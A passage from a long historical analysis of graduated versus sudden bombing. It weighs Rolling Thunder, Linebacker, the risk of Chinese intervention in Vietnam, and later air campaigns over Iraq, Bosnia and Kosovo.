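In April and September 1964 the Pentagon ran two war games, Sigma I and Sigma II, to work out how Hanoi would respond to bombing. Officials and officers played the governments involved. In both games, the American side raised the pressure on the North, the players acting for Hanoi kept up the war in the South, and bombing failed to end it. Rolling Thunder later went much the same way. But the games mostly tested rising pressure rather than the all-out opening attack that the Air Force wanted, and Americans decided how Hanoi would react.

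The best forecast for a heavier campaign is the CIA's *Communist Reactions to Possible US Courses of Action Against North Vietnam* (1965), an intelligence estimate of 18 February that McCone relied on when he asked Johnson to hit harder. It predicted that a few more light raids would change nothing, and said the militant majority in Hanoi probably saw such raids as the actions of a foe trying to ward off defeat. If the United States threatened a sustained campaign, it predicted "mixed feelings of trepidation and skepticism", and that Hanoi would for a time try diplomacy, propaganda and further attacks in the South to make the Americans stop.

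They thought that under a vigorous, damaging campaign, Hanoi was only "somewhat more likely" to seek a respite than to intensify the struggle and accept the destruction in the hope of an early victory. They thought it more likely to seek a respite if Washington had indicated that a sharp reduction in Viet Cong activity would bring relief. But they judged it extremely unlikely that Hanoi would go so far as to abandon the insurgency or its intention of unifying Vietnam.

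Both sides of the debate can cite this estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that "somewhat more likely" means 60% and "extremely unlikely" means 5%. Heavy bombing would then be a reasonable bet for someone who wanted a lull or a conference, but it would have only a 5% chance of ending the war in the South, and it would risk a wider war. McCone hoped that a lull would lead to a settlement, but the analysts did not claim to know whether it would.

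The State Department's intelligence chief disagreed even with the first part. He thought Hanoi would see little benefit in a respite, because it would lose momentum when victory appeared near, lose face with the Viet Cong and raise morale in Saigon, and because the Americans might resume bombing whenever the Viet Cong resumed their attacks. In a second note he applied the hostage argument to the heavy option. Once the Americans had destroyed the main industrial and military targets around Hanoi and Haiphong, the North would have suffered the worst damage it could expect from the air, and would probably fight on and send its army into Laos and South Vietnam on a large scale.

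### What Hanoi had already accepted

The party's papers, which none of these forecasters had, are evidence of what Hanoi's leaders were thinking. If the leaders expected the worst in March 1965 and still chose to fight, they would have learned less from a heavy attack than the critics suppose.

In the invented units from earlier sections, unrestricted bombing does Hanoi 100 units of harm. Suppose Hanoi thinks the chance of such bombing is only 20%, so it expects 20 units of harm. If it holds out, this shows only that giving up the South would do it more than 20 units of harm. A heavy attack that made the rest of the bombing look certain would succeed if that harm were anywhere between 20 and 100. Now suppose Hanoi thinks the chance is 80% and still holds out. Giving up the South must then do it more than 80 units of harm, and the heavy attack succeeds only if the harm is between 80 and 100.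 The more likely Hanoi already thought unrestricted bombing was when it held out, the narrower the range in which a heavy attack would have worked.

Critics can reply that expecting a disaster is different from living through one, and this seems right. Asselin's account also gives them some support. Hanoi's leaders badly wanted to protect the industry they had built since 1954. In January 1965 they thought their party was unready for war, and some of its members had opposed escalation. A sudden threat to everything the North had built might have strengthened those opponents if it had come before the leadership committed itself.

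But the March session still called building the economy its most central task, and proposed to continue it during the war in smaller, scattered units. Le Duan told Chinese leaders in April 1966 that it would not matter if socialist development in the South were delayed for thirty or forty years. He needed their help, so he said some of this to impress them. Asselin's chapter *Hanoi's Politburo at War, 1969–1975* (2025) describes the leadership as at times extremely callous in pursuing reunification. Such leaders could perhaps have paused under a heavy attack, rebuilt and started again, but they seem much less likely to have given up the South.

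### The bombing of 1972

The closest thing to a test came seven years later, under President Richard Nixon. On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with regular divisions, tanks and heavy artillery, in what Americans call the Easter Offensive. By then most American ground troops had gone home. Hanoi wanted a coalition government in South Vietnam that included the communists and, according to *The Easter Offensive and the Second Air War*, reparations from the United States.

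In 1972 Washington made decisions much faster than it had in 1965. South Vietnamese forces abandoned the provincial capital of Quang Tri on 1 May, and the next day Hanoi's negotiators in Paris refused to make concessions. Nixon approved a plan to mine Haiphong harbour on 4 May and a bombing campaign on 5 May. The campaign's working title was Rolling Thunder Alpha, according to HistoryNet's *How Nixon’s Operation Linebacker Countered North Vietnam’s All-Out Bid*, but it was renamed Linebacker. It ran from 10 May to 23 October, and American aircraft dropped more than 150,000 tons of bombs on the North, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *May 10, 1972*. Linebacker was also the first sustained campaign to make extensive use of laser-guided and television-guided weapons.

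In October the two sides reached a draft settlement. Hanoi dropped its insistence on a coalition government in Saigon, and Washington accepted that North Vietnamese troops could stay in the South. South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, refused to agree, and the talks broke down in December. Nixon then sent B-52 heavy bombers against the Hanoi and Haiphong area for eleven days in an operation called Linebacker II. The Americans lost 15 B-52s, and Hanoi counted more than 1,600 civilian dead. Talks resumed in January, and on January 27 the parties signed an agreement that differed little from the October draft.

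| | Rolling Thunder | Linebacker I | Linebacker II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | March 1965 to the end of October 1968 | 10 May to 23 October 1972 | eleven days in late December 1972 |
| Main targets | supply routes, with fuel and industry later; ports left open | roads, bridges, power plants, warehouses and fuel; ports mined | rail yards, power plants and stores around Hanoi and Haiphong |
| Bombs dropped on the North | about 864,000 tons | more than 150,000 tons | about 20,000 tons |
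| Average per day | about 640 tons | about 900 tons | about 1,800 tons |
| What Washington wanted | an end to Hanoi's part in the southern war | an end to the invasion and an acceptable settlement | a return to talks and a signature |
| What followed | Hanoi fought on; talks began after a partial halt | the invasion stalled; draft settlement in October | agreement in January, close to the October draft |

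By daily average, Linebacker I was only about 40% heavier than Rolling Thunder. It differed more in its targets, its accuracy and the closing of the ports. The 1972 bombing is also an imperfect example of sudden force, since it might be described as graduated escalation in three large steps, with a reward in the middle. American aircraft began bombing the southern part of the North in early April. Nixon widened the campaign in May, reduced it in October when Hanoi made concessions, and sent the B-52s in December.

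### Why the war ended as it did

Douglas Pike, an American diplomat and a leading expert on the Vietnamese communists, drew the critics' conclusion at a symposium in 1983. Comparing Rolling Thunder with the December raids (Linebacker II), he said that if the United States had launched an assault like the December raids in 1965, the war "might have been over within a matter of months, even weeks". He acknowledged that conditions had changed vastly in seven years. *Coercion from the Air* (Duff, 2017), a student monograph by an Air Force officer, likewise credits Linebacker II with bringing Hanoi back to the table.

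Pike's critics should admit that a large attack in early 1965, when the North had no missiles in use and few fighters, would have met far weaker defences than the B-52s did in December 1972. According to White, a naval officer who compared the two campaigns, the United States lost 321 aircraft in 1967, the peak year of Rolling Thunder, or a little less than one a day. In December 1972 it lost more than one a day in B-52s alone. Heavy bombing early in the war would probably have led to fewer aircraft losses.

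But the December raids did not make Hanoi give up the South, withdraw its army or accept a permanent division of the country, which is roughly what Johnson had wanted in 1965. North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975. Hanoi had already accepted most of the terms of a draft agreement two months earlier, so the raids had only a small gap to close. Duff notes that Nixon also intended them to show American resolve to South Vietnam, whose president had rejected the draft.

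Clodfelter's dissertation, *Air Power and Limited War* (1987), gives the fullest list of what had changed by 1972. Nixon wanted to leave Vietnam without abandoning Saigon to an imminent takeover, a much smaller aim than Johnson's goal of a stable non-communist South. Nixon's diplomacy with China and the Soviet Union, the departure of American ground troops and Hanoi's open aggression had removed many of the constraints that had limited Johnson. North Vietnam was fighting a conventional war, which suited American bombing doctrine. Guided bombs made the attacks more accurate, and the invasion came just before the best flying weather of the year.

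Almost none of this was available in 1965. A 28-day assault in February or March would have had to use unguided bombs, in a season of poor flying weather, against a country supporting guerrillas who needed few supplies. Clodfelter is open to the idea that air power can coerce, and he counts Nixon's bombing as a political success. He started his research because John Allen, a veteran of three B-52 missions in December 1972, could not understand why the campaign had stopped suddenly instead of continuing until Hanoi surrendered. It seems to have stopped because Nixon was not demanding surrender.

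In *Breaker of Armies*, an article in the journal International Security, Phil Haun and Colin Jackson go further and argue that the two Linebacker campaigns did little to stop the offensive or extract concessions. They instead credit the air strikes on the North Vietnamese army inside South Vietnam. American advisers on the ground and controllers in light aircraft directed those strikes, while a reasonably effective South Vietnamese army held the line and made the attackers concentrate their forces. On this view, Hanoi settled because its offensive had failed, which is close to Pape's theory of denial.

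The timing gives them some support. North Vietnamese attacks on Kontum and An Loc, two of the offensive's main objectives, had failed by June, only weeks after the bombing and mining began in earnest. An army that has stockpiled for a spring offensive does not usually run short that quickly. The fighting around Quang Tri lasted until September, though, and shortages could have mattered more there. Wayne Thompson, the Air Force historian, gives the campaigns over the North more credit. In *Gradualism on Trial*, he explains that the events of 1972 gave him a more positive view of the Air Force's record, but he names the Linebacker campaigns, the mining of the ports and the air operations in the South together. The argument continues because they all happened at the same time.

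If Haun and Jackson are right, the sudden bombing of the North did not move Hanoi, so 1972 supports neither Pike nor graduated pressure on the North. Even on Clodfelter's more favourable view, 1972 shows at most that heavy bombing can help secure an agreement when the other side has already obtained much of what it wanted. The case for a quick victory in 1965 then rests mainly on the weakness of the North's defences and on Bui Tin's remark that concentrated bombing would have hurt. The February estimate, the party's preparations and the size of the American demand all count against it. A heavy attack might well have brought a lull, perhaps even a conference, but a settlement that ended the war in the South looks very unlikely.

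Politburo records could help answer this question too, although no document can show how people would have behaved in a war that did not happen. For 1965, they might show whether any faction proposed reducing the southern war to protect northern industry, or whether the leaders ever discussed a level of damage at which they would stop. For 1972, the records of September and October might show whether the leaders who approved the concessions talked mainly about ruined divisions at Quang Tri, which would favor Haun and Jackson's explanation, or about closed ports and dwindling fuel, which would give Linebacker I more credit. If the January papers contain any important concession that Hanoi had refused in December, Pike's reading of the Christmas bombing would look much stronger.

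## Whether faster escalation would have brought China into the war

American officials who preferred small steps in 1965 were largely trying to avoid a war with China. The slow pace was wise, whatever its effect on Hanoi, if a heavy attack on North Vietnam would have started that war. If China would have stayed out anyway, the small steps gave North Vietnam time to prepare and gained the Americans little.

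### Korea and George Ball's warning

In the autumn of 1950 American-led forces were pursuing the defeated North Korean army towards the Chinese border. President Truman had disregarded China's warning not to cross the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. When he asked General Douglas MacArthur whether China might enter the war, MacArthur said there was "very little chance" of it. Chinese soldiers were already crossing into North Korea. By late November about 300,000 of them had attacked, forcing MacArthur's army into a long retreat.

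George Ball, who had doubted in 1964 that bombing would help, quoted that conversation to Johnson in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*. He wrote the memorandum between 24 and 26 January 1966, while Johnson was deciding whether to resume bombing, which was too late to influence the choices of early 1965. Ball argued that sustained bombing would probably lead to war with China within six to nine months, and perhaps to a limited war with the Soviet Union.

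He thought the bombing would grow whatever Johnson intended. Graduated pressure meant moving to more valuable targets, and in eleven months the raids had already moved from the southern supply routes towards Hanoi, Haiphong and the Chinese border. The Americans would have to attack new missile sites to protect their pilots, and would kill Russians or Chinese in doing so. Since nobody expected quick success in the South, frustration would push Washington towards attacking Haiphong harbour, the fuel stores, the power stations and the airfields. If American aircraft destroyed the airfields, North Vietnam's fighters might fly from China instead. Johnson would then have to tolerate attacks from Chinese bases or bomb China.

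Ball was sure that some level of bombing would bring China into the war, but he did not claim to know which level. He also rejected the argument that China would already have acted if it meant to act at all. Officials in Washington had reasoned the same way in 1950, until China attacked after letting the North Korean capital fall.

This argument counts against gradual bombing as much as against a sudden assault. Small steps let a government stop in time only if it recognises the other side's alarm, and Washington did not recognise China's alarm over Korea in 1950.

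Ball's forecast was wrong. Johnson resumed the bombing, and by the end of 1967 American aircraft had attacked fuel stores, power stations and airfields, three of the four kinds of target on Ball's list, without starting a war with China. A week before Ball wrote, the government's intelligence analysts had predicted more accurately that China would answer heavier raids with more engineers and supply troops, and possibly anti-aircraft units. The outcome does not show that the risk was negligible, though, because the bombing was extended to those targets slowly, and China was in political turmoil by the time most of them were attacked.

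### What Beijing told Washington

Chinese leaders also had the Korean War in mind. On 2 April 1965, a month after the first Rolling Thunder raid, Premier Zhou Enlai asked Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, to carry a message to Washington. According to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and Muhammad Ayub Khan* (1965), Zhou recalled that he had sent a warning through India's ambassador in 1950 and that the Americans had not believed it.

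The historian Qiang Zhai, in *Beijing and the Vietnam Conflict, 1964-1965*, lists four points in Zhou's message: China would not provoke a war with the United States; it meant what it said and would support any country the Americans attacked; it was prepared for war; and if the Americans bombed China, the war would have no boundaries. The transcript lists only the first three as the message to pass on. Zhou made the remark about boundaries elsewhere in the conversation.

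Zhai writes that Washington did not overlook this warning, but it seems to have arrived late. On 31 May the Chinese foreign minister, Chen Yi, gave the British chargé in Beijing much the same message, obviously meaning him to pass it on. A few days later William Bundy told Rusk, in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Bundy)*, that Ayub had not clearly conveyed the earlier version. Johnson's caution in the first three months, including the decision at Honolulu to level off the raids, therefore came more from the memory of Korea than from Zhou's message.

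Bundy took Chen Yi to mean that China would stay out unless the Americans attacked China itself, but would fight an all-out war if it came in. Neither Zhou nor Chen Yi said that bombing North Vietnam would mean war. *Sino-American Relations and the Vietnam War, 1964–66* argues that the two governments feared a wider war and tacitly agreed to limit their involvement. Washington had some idea of what Beijing was doing. On 9 June the CIA completed a working paper titled *The Sino-Vietnamese Effort to Limit American Actions in the Vietnam War*.

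### What Beijing told Hanoi

In early April Le Duan and North Vietnam's defence minister, Vo Nguyen Giap, went to Beijing and asked for troops, engineers and volunteer pilots. They hoped the pilots would keep American bombers south of the 19th or 20th parallel and defend Hanoi. Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, promised to send whatever Hanoi requested.

In early June the two countries' chiefs of staff worked out what this meant. The table shows the terms Zhai reports, with the message to Washington in the last row.

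| American action | What China said it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing the war as it was in June 1965, with bombing of the North | Provide support while North Vietnam did its own fighting | China sent supplies, engineers and anti-aircraft troops |
| Air and naval support for a South Vietnamese attack on the North | Send its own air and naval forces | The Americans never tried it |
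| A ground attack on the North by American troops | Hold its army in reserve for North Vietnam and fight when necessary | The Americans never tried it |
| An attack on China | Fight a war without boundaries | The Americans never mounted a deliberate attack |

Beijing soon gave less than Hanoi had hoped. On 16 July, according to a Vietnamese government paper of 1979, the Chinese general staff said the time was "not appropriate" to send pilots. Hanoi published the paper after the two countries had fallen out, but Zhai accepts that the pilots never came. He suggests that Beijing held back because its air force was too weak and it wanted to avoid fighting the Americans directly.

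China did send troops, more than 320,000 between June 1965 and March 1973 by Zhai's count. The US Army historian Erik Villard, writing for HistoryNet, counts 150,000 anti-aircraft troops in 16 divisions between August 1965 and March 1969, and 170,000 engineers, who repaired roads, bridges and airfields. These totals cover several years, so far fewer were in the country at any one time. About 1,100 died, and more than 4,000 were wounded.

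The political scientist Allen Whiting, whose work Zhai cites, thought China wanted Washington to know about these troops. They wore their own uniforms, and American intelligence could track them with aerial photographs and radio intercepts. Whiting concluded that they helped to deter an American invasion of the North. Ball took much of his reply to the sceptics from a memorandum by Whiting, who had worked on the question as a State Department analyst.

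For more than three years, Chinese gunners fired at American aircraft and American bombs killed Chinese soldiers, but neither government treated this as a war between them. Both seem to have been willing to overlook a good deal of fighting as long as it happened over North Vietnam and the Chinese only helped to defend the country.

### Walton and Moyar's reply

C. Dale Walton (2002), in *Washington Deterred*, argues that the memory of Korea misled Johnson and McNamara about the risk of Chinese intervention. In 1950 the Chinese communists had held power for about a year. Their capital and main industrial region were close to Korea, and they feared a joint attack by the Americans and the Taiwan-based Nationalists. In 1965 their government was secure, and nothing it valued as highly lay near the Vietnamese border. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, his forced industrialisation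 campaign, had weakened the army. The quarrel with Moscow had left China's northern frontier exposed, and the roads and railways into Vietnam could not have supplied a large Chinese force under American air attack.

Mark Moyar agrees that the risk was low. Kort reports that Moyar relies partly on what Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow, who published his account in February 1965. Snow summarised Mao as saying that China would not send its armies beyond its borders to fight, and would fight only if the United States attacked it.

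Mao gave that interview on 9 January, before Rolling Thunder began. According to Zhai, he also told Snow that Washington would not extend the war to North Vietnam, because Rusk had said so. Two days after the interview, Chinese forces received orders not to fire on American aircraft that strayed into Chinese airspace. When American aircraft flew over China's Hainan Island on 8 and 9 April, Mao cancelled those orders and told his commanders to strike. On 28 April he had them prepare for American paratroopers landing deep inside China. A few weeks of light bombing had changed his mood considerably, so the interview is weak evidence of how he would have reacted to a 28-day assault.

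Zhou and Chen Yi repeated the main point of the interview after the bombing had started, which supports Moyar. But their assurances to Washington do not match what Chinese generals told Hanoi in June, when they promised to fight if necessary against an American invasion of the North. An American official who relied on Snow and Chen Yi would have thought an invasion safer than it was. The promises to Hanoi were not fully reliable either, since China did not send the pilots it had promised.

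Walton accepts that very energetic action against the North would have carried a "substantial possibility" of Chinese intervention, though he thinks China would probably have fought only in what it saw as self-defence. He believes the danger was greatest between 1962 and 1965, after China's famine and before the Cultural Revolution began in 1966. McCone and the Air Force wanted heavier bombing in early 1965, within the period Walton considers most dangerous.

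He adds that Chinese intervention probably would not have prevented a good outcome for the United States. Even if he is right, a war with China would have been a disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a war would have been ten times as bad for the United States as losing South Vietnam. If a heavy campaign would have raised the chance of saving South Vietnam by 5 percentage points, it would have been worth an added risk of war with China of at most half a point. If it would have raised that chance by 50 points, an added risk of up to 5 points would have been acceptable. People may therefore disagree about whether the risk of war with China was acceptable because they disagree about how likely a heavy campaign was to make Hanoi give in.

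### Bombing the North and invading it

Zhai thinks Johnson's critics were wrong. He told Tim DiIorio, in *China Contributed Substantially to Vietnam War Victory, Claims Scholar*, that Mao was seriously prepared to intervene and that more drastic American measures would have created a real danger of war with China. But in the same interview he says that China would send ground troops if the Americans invaded the North, and engineers and anti-aircraft units if they only bombed it. His evidence is therefore a good reason for not invading, but a much weaker reason for limiting the bombing.

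According to the Chinese research Villard summarises, Beijing would have given Hanoi more aid but left the fighting to the North Vietnamese if the Americans had occupied only the southern part of North Vietnam. It was prepared to send combat units if they invaded the upper regions or bombed southern China. Another article on HistoryNet argues that threatening a limited invasion in 1965 was a missed opportunity, and quotes Giap warning his subordinates not to provoke even a small ground war in the North. Giap's fear shows that such a threat would have worried Hanoi, but American troops might not have stopped where they meant to, just as they had not stopped at the 38th parallel in Korea in 1950.

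The evidence suggests that faster bombing would not have brought China into the war. The terms of June 1965 do not mention the pace of the raids, and the heavier raids of 1966 and 1967 led China to increase its support but not to enter the war. Attacks on fuel, power stations and unfinished missile sites seem to have carried little risk of war with China, though some of the missile crews were Soviet. The main risk in mining Haiphong was the Soviet reaction, but mining would also have made Hanoi more dependent on the railways from China.

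The airfields were more dangerous, for the reason Ball gave. In *SNIE 10-12-65* (1965), an intelligence estimate from December, representatives of three agencies put the chances at about even that, if raids near the border continued, China would let North Vietnamese fighters operate from its bases or send its own. According to an estimate from April of that year, if the Americans bombed Chinese bases being used this way, a major Chinese military response was somewhat more likely than a Chinese retreat.

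Faster escalation would have added a risk that the agreement between Beijing and Hanoi does not cover. Chinese leaders were preparing for an American attack in the spring of 1965, and they might have mistaken a sudden assault on 94 targets for the start of an invasion. This is a reasonable argument for a slower start, but it would have justified only the few weeks needed to show that no invasion was coming, not holding the raids level for months.

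Johnson's advisers could not have known all this when they chose. In February 1965 they had the Korean War, China's public threats and Snow's article to go on, and caution about China was sensible. By early June they also had Chen Yi's message, which made heavier bombing look safer than it had in February, provided it stayed well away from the Chinese border. They did not know about China's agreement with Hanoi, which Chinese historians described only decades later, so the case against an invasion was stronger than they could prove.

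From June, Johnson could have bombed more heavily while assuring Beijing through the British that he would not invade the North or attack China. But Hanoi would probably have learned of the assurance and had less reason to fear an invasion.

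## Slow and sudden pressure after Vietnam: Iraq, Bosnia, Kosovo and Ukraine

American officers who had served in Vietnam as captains and majors were generals by the late 1980s, and many of them agreed with the critics of slow escalation. Later wars partly test that view. The United States and its allies have since tried sudden pressure at least once and slow pressure several times, but none of these cases differs from Vietnam only in pace.

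### From Vietnam to Instant Thunder

In a speech on 28 November 1984, Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defense secretary, set out six tests for sending American troops into combat. Thirteen months earlier, a truck bomb in Beirut had killed 241 American servicemen on a peacekeeping mission with no clear military purpose. Weinberger wanted the United States to fight only for vital interests, as a last resort, with clear objectives and reasonable assurance of support from Congress and the public. He also wanted it to keep checking that its forces still fitted its objectives. The test that owed most to Vietnam was that the United States should either send enough force to win or send no troops at all.

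None of Weinberger's six tests concerns the speed of escalation. A government could pass them all with an air campaign that escalated in steps, as long as it had decided beforehand to see the campaign through. The Joint Chiefs would have accepted roughly that in 1964. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, objected to the tests because he thought diplomacy sometimes needed small uses of force that Weinberger would have ruled out.

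Colin Powell, who had served two tours in Vietnam and was Weinberger's military assistant at the time of the speech, came closer to a rule about pace. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs from 1989 to 1993, he argued for decisive force, meaning that a government should settle its objective and then use more than enough force to achieve it quickly. He distrusted officials who asked for limited strikes because he suspected they did not much care whether the strikes achieved anything.

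Within days of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990, an air force staff at the Pentagon under Colonel John Warden had drafted an air campaign called Instant Thunder. They chose the name as the opposite of Rolling Thunder in Vietnam. American aircraft would hit 84 targets in about six days, close to the number the Joint Chiefs had listed in 1964. The targets, mostly in and around Baghdad, were leadership sites, communications, electricity and air defences. Warden thought the shock could drive Iraq out of Kuwait, or its president, Saddam Hussein, out of power, even if the campaign largely ignored the Iraqi army.

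His superiors did not accept that part. Powell wanted the Iraqi army destroyed, not sent home. General Charles Horner, who would command the air campaign, worried about Iraqi tanks rolling into Saudi Arabia while American bombers were over Baghdad. The final plan kept Warden's opening attack and added weeks of bombing against Iraqi forces in and near Kuwait.

### Iraq, 1991

The bombing began on 17 January 1991 and went on for nearly six weeks before the ground attack of 24 February, which freed Kuwait in about a hundred hours. American aircraft dropped roughly 2,000 tons of bombs a day, about three times the daily average of Rolling Thunder. Much of Baghdad lost its electricity on the first night, and Iraq's air defences never again worked as a coordinated system. The coalition lost about forty aircraft in combat.

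The Gulf War is a less clear test of sudden pressure than its result suggests. The attack on Baghdad was about as sudden and heavy as any critic of Rolling Thunder could have wanted, but it did not make Saddam leave Kuwait within the six days Warden had planned, or within twenty. Saddam first made a conditional offer to withdraw on 15 February. A week later he accepted a Soviet plan to withdraw over three weeks. President Bush found this too slow and demanded that the withdrawal start by noon on 23 February. Pape counts the Iraqi offers as a success for coercion by denial, since they came after the bombing had wrecked much of the army in Kuwait and cut its supplies. On that reading, the bombing of the army mattered more than the shock to the capital.

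Stockton (2001), in *Seeking Middle Ground*, classed the war's aims as essentially coercive because the coalition wanted Iraq to reverse what it had done. That describes the threats and sanctions of 1990 well, and possibly the air campaign, but not the ground war. The coalition took Kuwait by force, which in the terms used here is conquest, though it stopped at Kuwait and left Saddam in power. Saddam later obstructed the inspectors who came to disarm him.

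The sudden attack also followed five and a half months of slow preparation. George and Simons note that governments sometimes choose coercive diplomacy because they are not yet militarily or politically ready to do anything else, and they cite Bush's first response to the invasion as an example. He could not have ordered Instant Thunder on a useful scale in the first week of August. Iraq used the time to dig in and reinforce, but the coalition gained far more from it.

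Most other conditions also differed from 1965. The Soviet Union had long been Iraq's main arms supplier, but it suspended deliveries after the invasion of Kuwait and did not threaten to intervene. The Iraqi army was in open desert and depended on large supply deliveries that bombing could interrupt. The demand was limited to Kuwait, which Iraq had held for a few months. Washington had no reason to fear that China would send an army, so it had much less reason to escalate slowly.

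### Bosnia, 1995

Bosnia had a long period of slow pressure followed by a short, sharper one. In 1993 the Clinton administration demanded that the warring parties let aid through and accept a peace plan, and hinted at air strikes. George and Simons, writing that year, called this a "try-and-see" approach. In April the United Nations authorised NATO to enforce a flight ban that the UN had declared six months earlier. European governments objected to stronger action, and the Bosnian Serbs kept most of the land they had taken.

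In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, a town under UN protection, and murdered more than 7,000 men and boys. On 28 August mortar shells killed 43 people at a market in Sarajevo. NATO then began Operation Deliberate Force. *European Contributions to Operation Allied Force* (Peters, Johnson and colleagues, 2001) gives its dates as 29 August to 14 September. Allied aircraft flew about 3,500 sorties and dropped about a thousand bombs, roughly two-thirds of them guided, on some 50 groups of targets. NATO wanted the Bosnian Serbs to pull their heavy guns back from Sarajevo and stop attacking the protected towns. It stopped bombing for several days at the start of September to see whether they would comply, and resumed when they did not. They then agreed, and a peace conference at Dayton, Ohio, ended the war in November.

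A ground offensive ran alongside the bombing. Croatia's army had retaken the Serb-held Krajina region in four days in early August. In September Croatian and Bosnian government troops advanced through western Bosnia, and the Serb share of the country fell from about 70% to about half, close to the division that American negotiators were proposing. The Bosnian Serbs were thus losing territory that NATO wanted them to give up in negotiations. Their patron, the Serbian president Slobodan Milosevic, was under economic sanctions and wanted a settlement.

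The bombing coincided with a battlefield defeat, as in Vietnam in 1972, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Admirers of the operation can point out that two weeks of firm bombing followed two years in which hints had achieved little, but the Bosnian Serbs were also much weaker in September 1995 than in 1993. The bombing was hardly a case of maximum force, since it was small by the standards of the 1991 air war against Iraq and included a pause to allow compliance.

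### Kosovo: from a few days to 78

Kosovo was a mostly ethnic Albanian province of Serbia, which with Montenegro made up what was left of Yugoslavia. In 1998 Serbian forces began a brutal campaign against an Albanian guerrilla movement, the Kosovo Liberation Army. NATO threatened air strikes that October, and Milosevic, by then Yugoslavia's president, agreed to withdraw some of his forces, but he sent them back over the winter. In early 1999 he rejected terms that would have put NATO peacekeepers in the province. NATO began bombing on 24 March.

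The 1998 threat to bomb over Kosovo worked for a while without any bombing, but people remember the 1999 air campaign better. Gurantz (2022) argues in *Does punishment work?* that this kind of selective memory biases the literature on air power, because the famous campaigns are mostly ones in which threats had already failed against a stubborn opponent. Kosovo is still the most useful case here, because critics condemned the campaign's gradual escalation at the time, yet Yugoslavia gave way.

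Lambeth's study for the US Air Force, *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001), found that nearly all NATO's leaders assumed the operation would take two to four days. Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said on television the first evening that she did not see it as a long-term operation. Ivo Daalder and Michael O'Hanlon explain in *Winning Ugly* (chapter put online by Brookings, 2016) that the administration had recent short operations in mind, including four days of strikes on Iraq the previous December. President Clinton said publicly that he did not intend to send troops to fight.

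| | Late March 1999 | Early June 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO aircraft committed | about 430 | 1,045 |
| Targets on NATO's master list | 169 | more than 976 |
| Length of the campaign | two to four days expected | 78 days fought |

The early figures and the count of targets come from Lambeth, and the later number of aircraft comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch*. The growth in targets looks faster than it was, because planners could list a target long before the allied governments approved an attack on it. NATO had flown more than 38,000 sorties by the end, according to Peters and colleagues.

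NATO planned to bomb in three phases, starting with air defences, then forces in Kosovo and their supply lines, then targets in and around Belgrade. Clark, the American general in command of NATO's forces, got permission for the second phase on the fourth day. The phases blurred, and for the first weeks NATO flew about 50 strike sorties a night, compared with nearly a thousand a day against Iraq in 1991. NATO took twelve days to fly as many strikes as the coalition against Iraq had flown in its first twelve hours. This was partly because of bad weather, as only four of the first nine days were clear enough for laser-guided bombs. By the end of the first month, as many as 80% of the strikes were on fixed targets that NATO had already hit.

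Milosevic used the time much as McCone had predicted Hanoi would. His troops in Kosovo dispersed and hid their tanks, and air defence crews kept their radars switched off so NATO could not find them. Engineers sometimes repaired damaged air defence sites within a day. Meanwhile Serb forces, often a few men in a single vehicle, went from village to village burning houses and killing people, until they had driven most of Kosovo's 1.8 million ethnic Albanians from their homes. In late April Clark admitted that Milosevic might have more troops in Kosovo than when the bombing began.

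Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who ran the air war, thought NATO had started with the wrong targets. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would have gone for "the head of the snake on the first night" and cut off Belgrade's electricity. Clark gave priority to attacking the Yugoslav army in Kosovo, which was doing the killing. Short doubted that aircraft could stop men with rifles and petrol, and wanted to hurt the people giving them orders. Retired officers agreed with him, including Horner, who said NATO was training the Serbs to live with air attacks.

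*USAF Aerospace-Power Doctrine*, an article by the air force officer Strickland, describes how airmen disagreed after the war. Some thought the result vindicated their doctrine of decisive air power, and others thought NATO had misapplied that doctrine. Lambeth, whose position is between the two, calls the bombing a success and the strategy poor, but he criticises NATO's leaders at least as strongly for ruling out a ground invasion as for the slow start. Troops who feared an invasion would have had to mass on the roads and dig in at the border, where pilots could have found them. On that argument, even very heavy bombing in the first week would have left Milosevic's men free to empty the villages.

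### Why the allies agreed only to small steps

NATO needed the unanimous consent of its 19 members, and many of their governments would not have voted for the campaign that Short wanted. On the sixth day Clark asked to attack the defence and interior ministries in Belgrade, and the allies said this was premature. The Dutch refused to let NATO bomb Milosevic's presidential palace because it contained a Rembrandt. Some ambassadors would not approve attacks on occupied barracks, for fear of killing too many conscripts. France opposed wrecking the electricity supply, so on 3 May American aircraft dropped bombs that scattered carbon threads over the transformer yards. The threads cut power to 70% of the country, but workers restored it within 15 hours.

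Admiral James Ellis, Short's American superior, also disliked the slow pace, but thought the alliance could not have fought any other way. He said the allies might easily have declined if they had known at the start that the campaign would last 78 days. More than 90% of Greeks sympathised with the Serbs, yet the Greek government stayed with the alliance throughout. Stockton reports that NATO officials believed a massive air campaign at the outset would have split the alliance.

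Lambeth answers that a coalition does not have to fight gradually, since the 1991 coalition against Iraq did not. The comparison seems weak because the countries that fought Iraq had volunteered, and several felt directly threatened. No NATO member was in danger from Milosevic, and a single refusal could have stopped the campaign. Short's remedy was to lock the political leaders in a room before the bombing began and make them agree on the rules. An air force historian whom Lambeth thanks in a footnote replied that the allies had agreed at the start, but only on 91 targets and two nights of bombing. He thought NATO's real mistake was to avoid saying what it would do if Milosevic held out.

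Allied resolve grew as the bombing went on, which the critics of Rolling Thunder would not have expected. Television pictures of the refugees hardened opinion in allied countries, and when NATO's leaders met in Washington on 23–25 April for the alliance's fiftieth anniversary, they resolved not to lose. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Made It Work* traces the military side of this change to early April, when planners proposed more than doubling the strike aircraft in the region. Milosevic refused to stop and made the expulsions worse, which gave the allies the agreement they had lacked in March. That agreement might not have lasted. As the bombing entered its third month, Ellis feared that allied unity could collapse within three weeks unless something changed.

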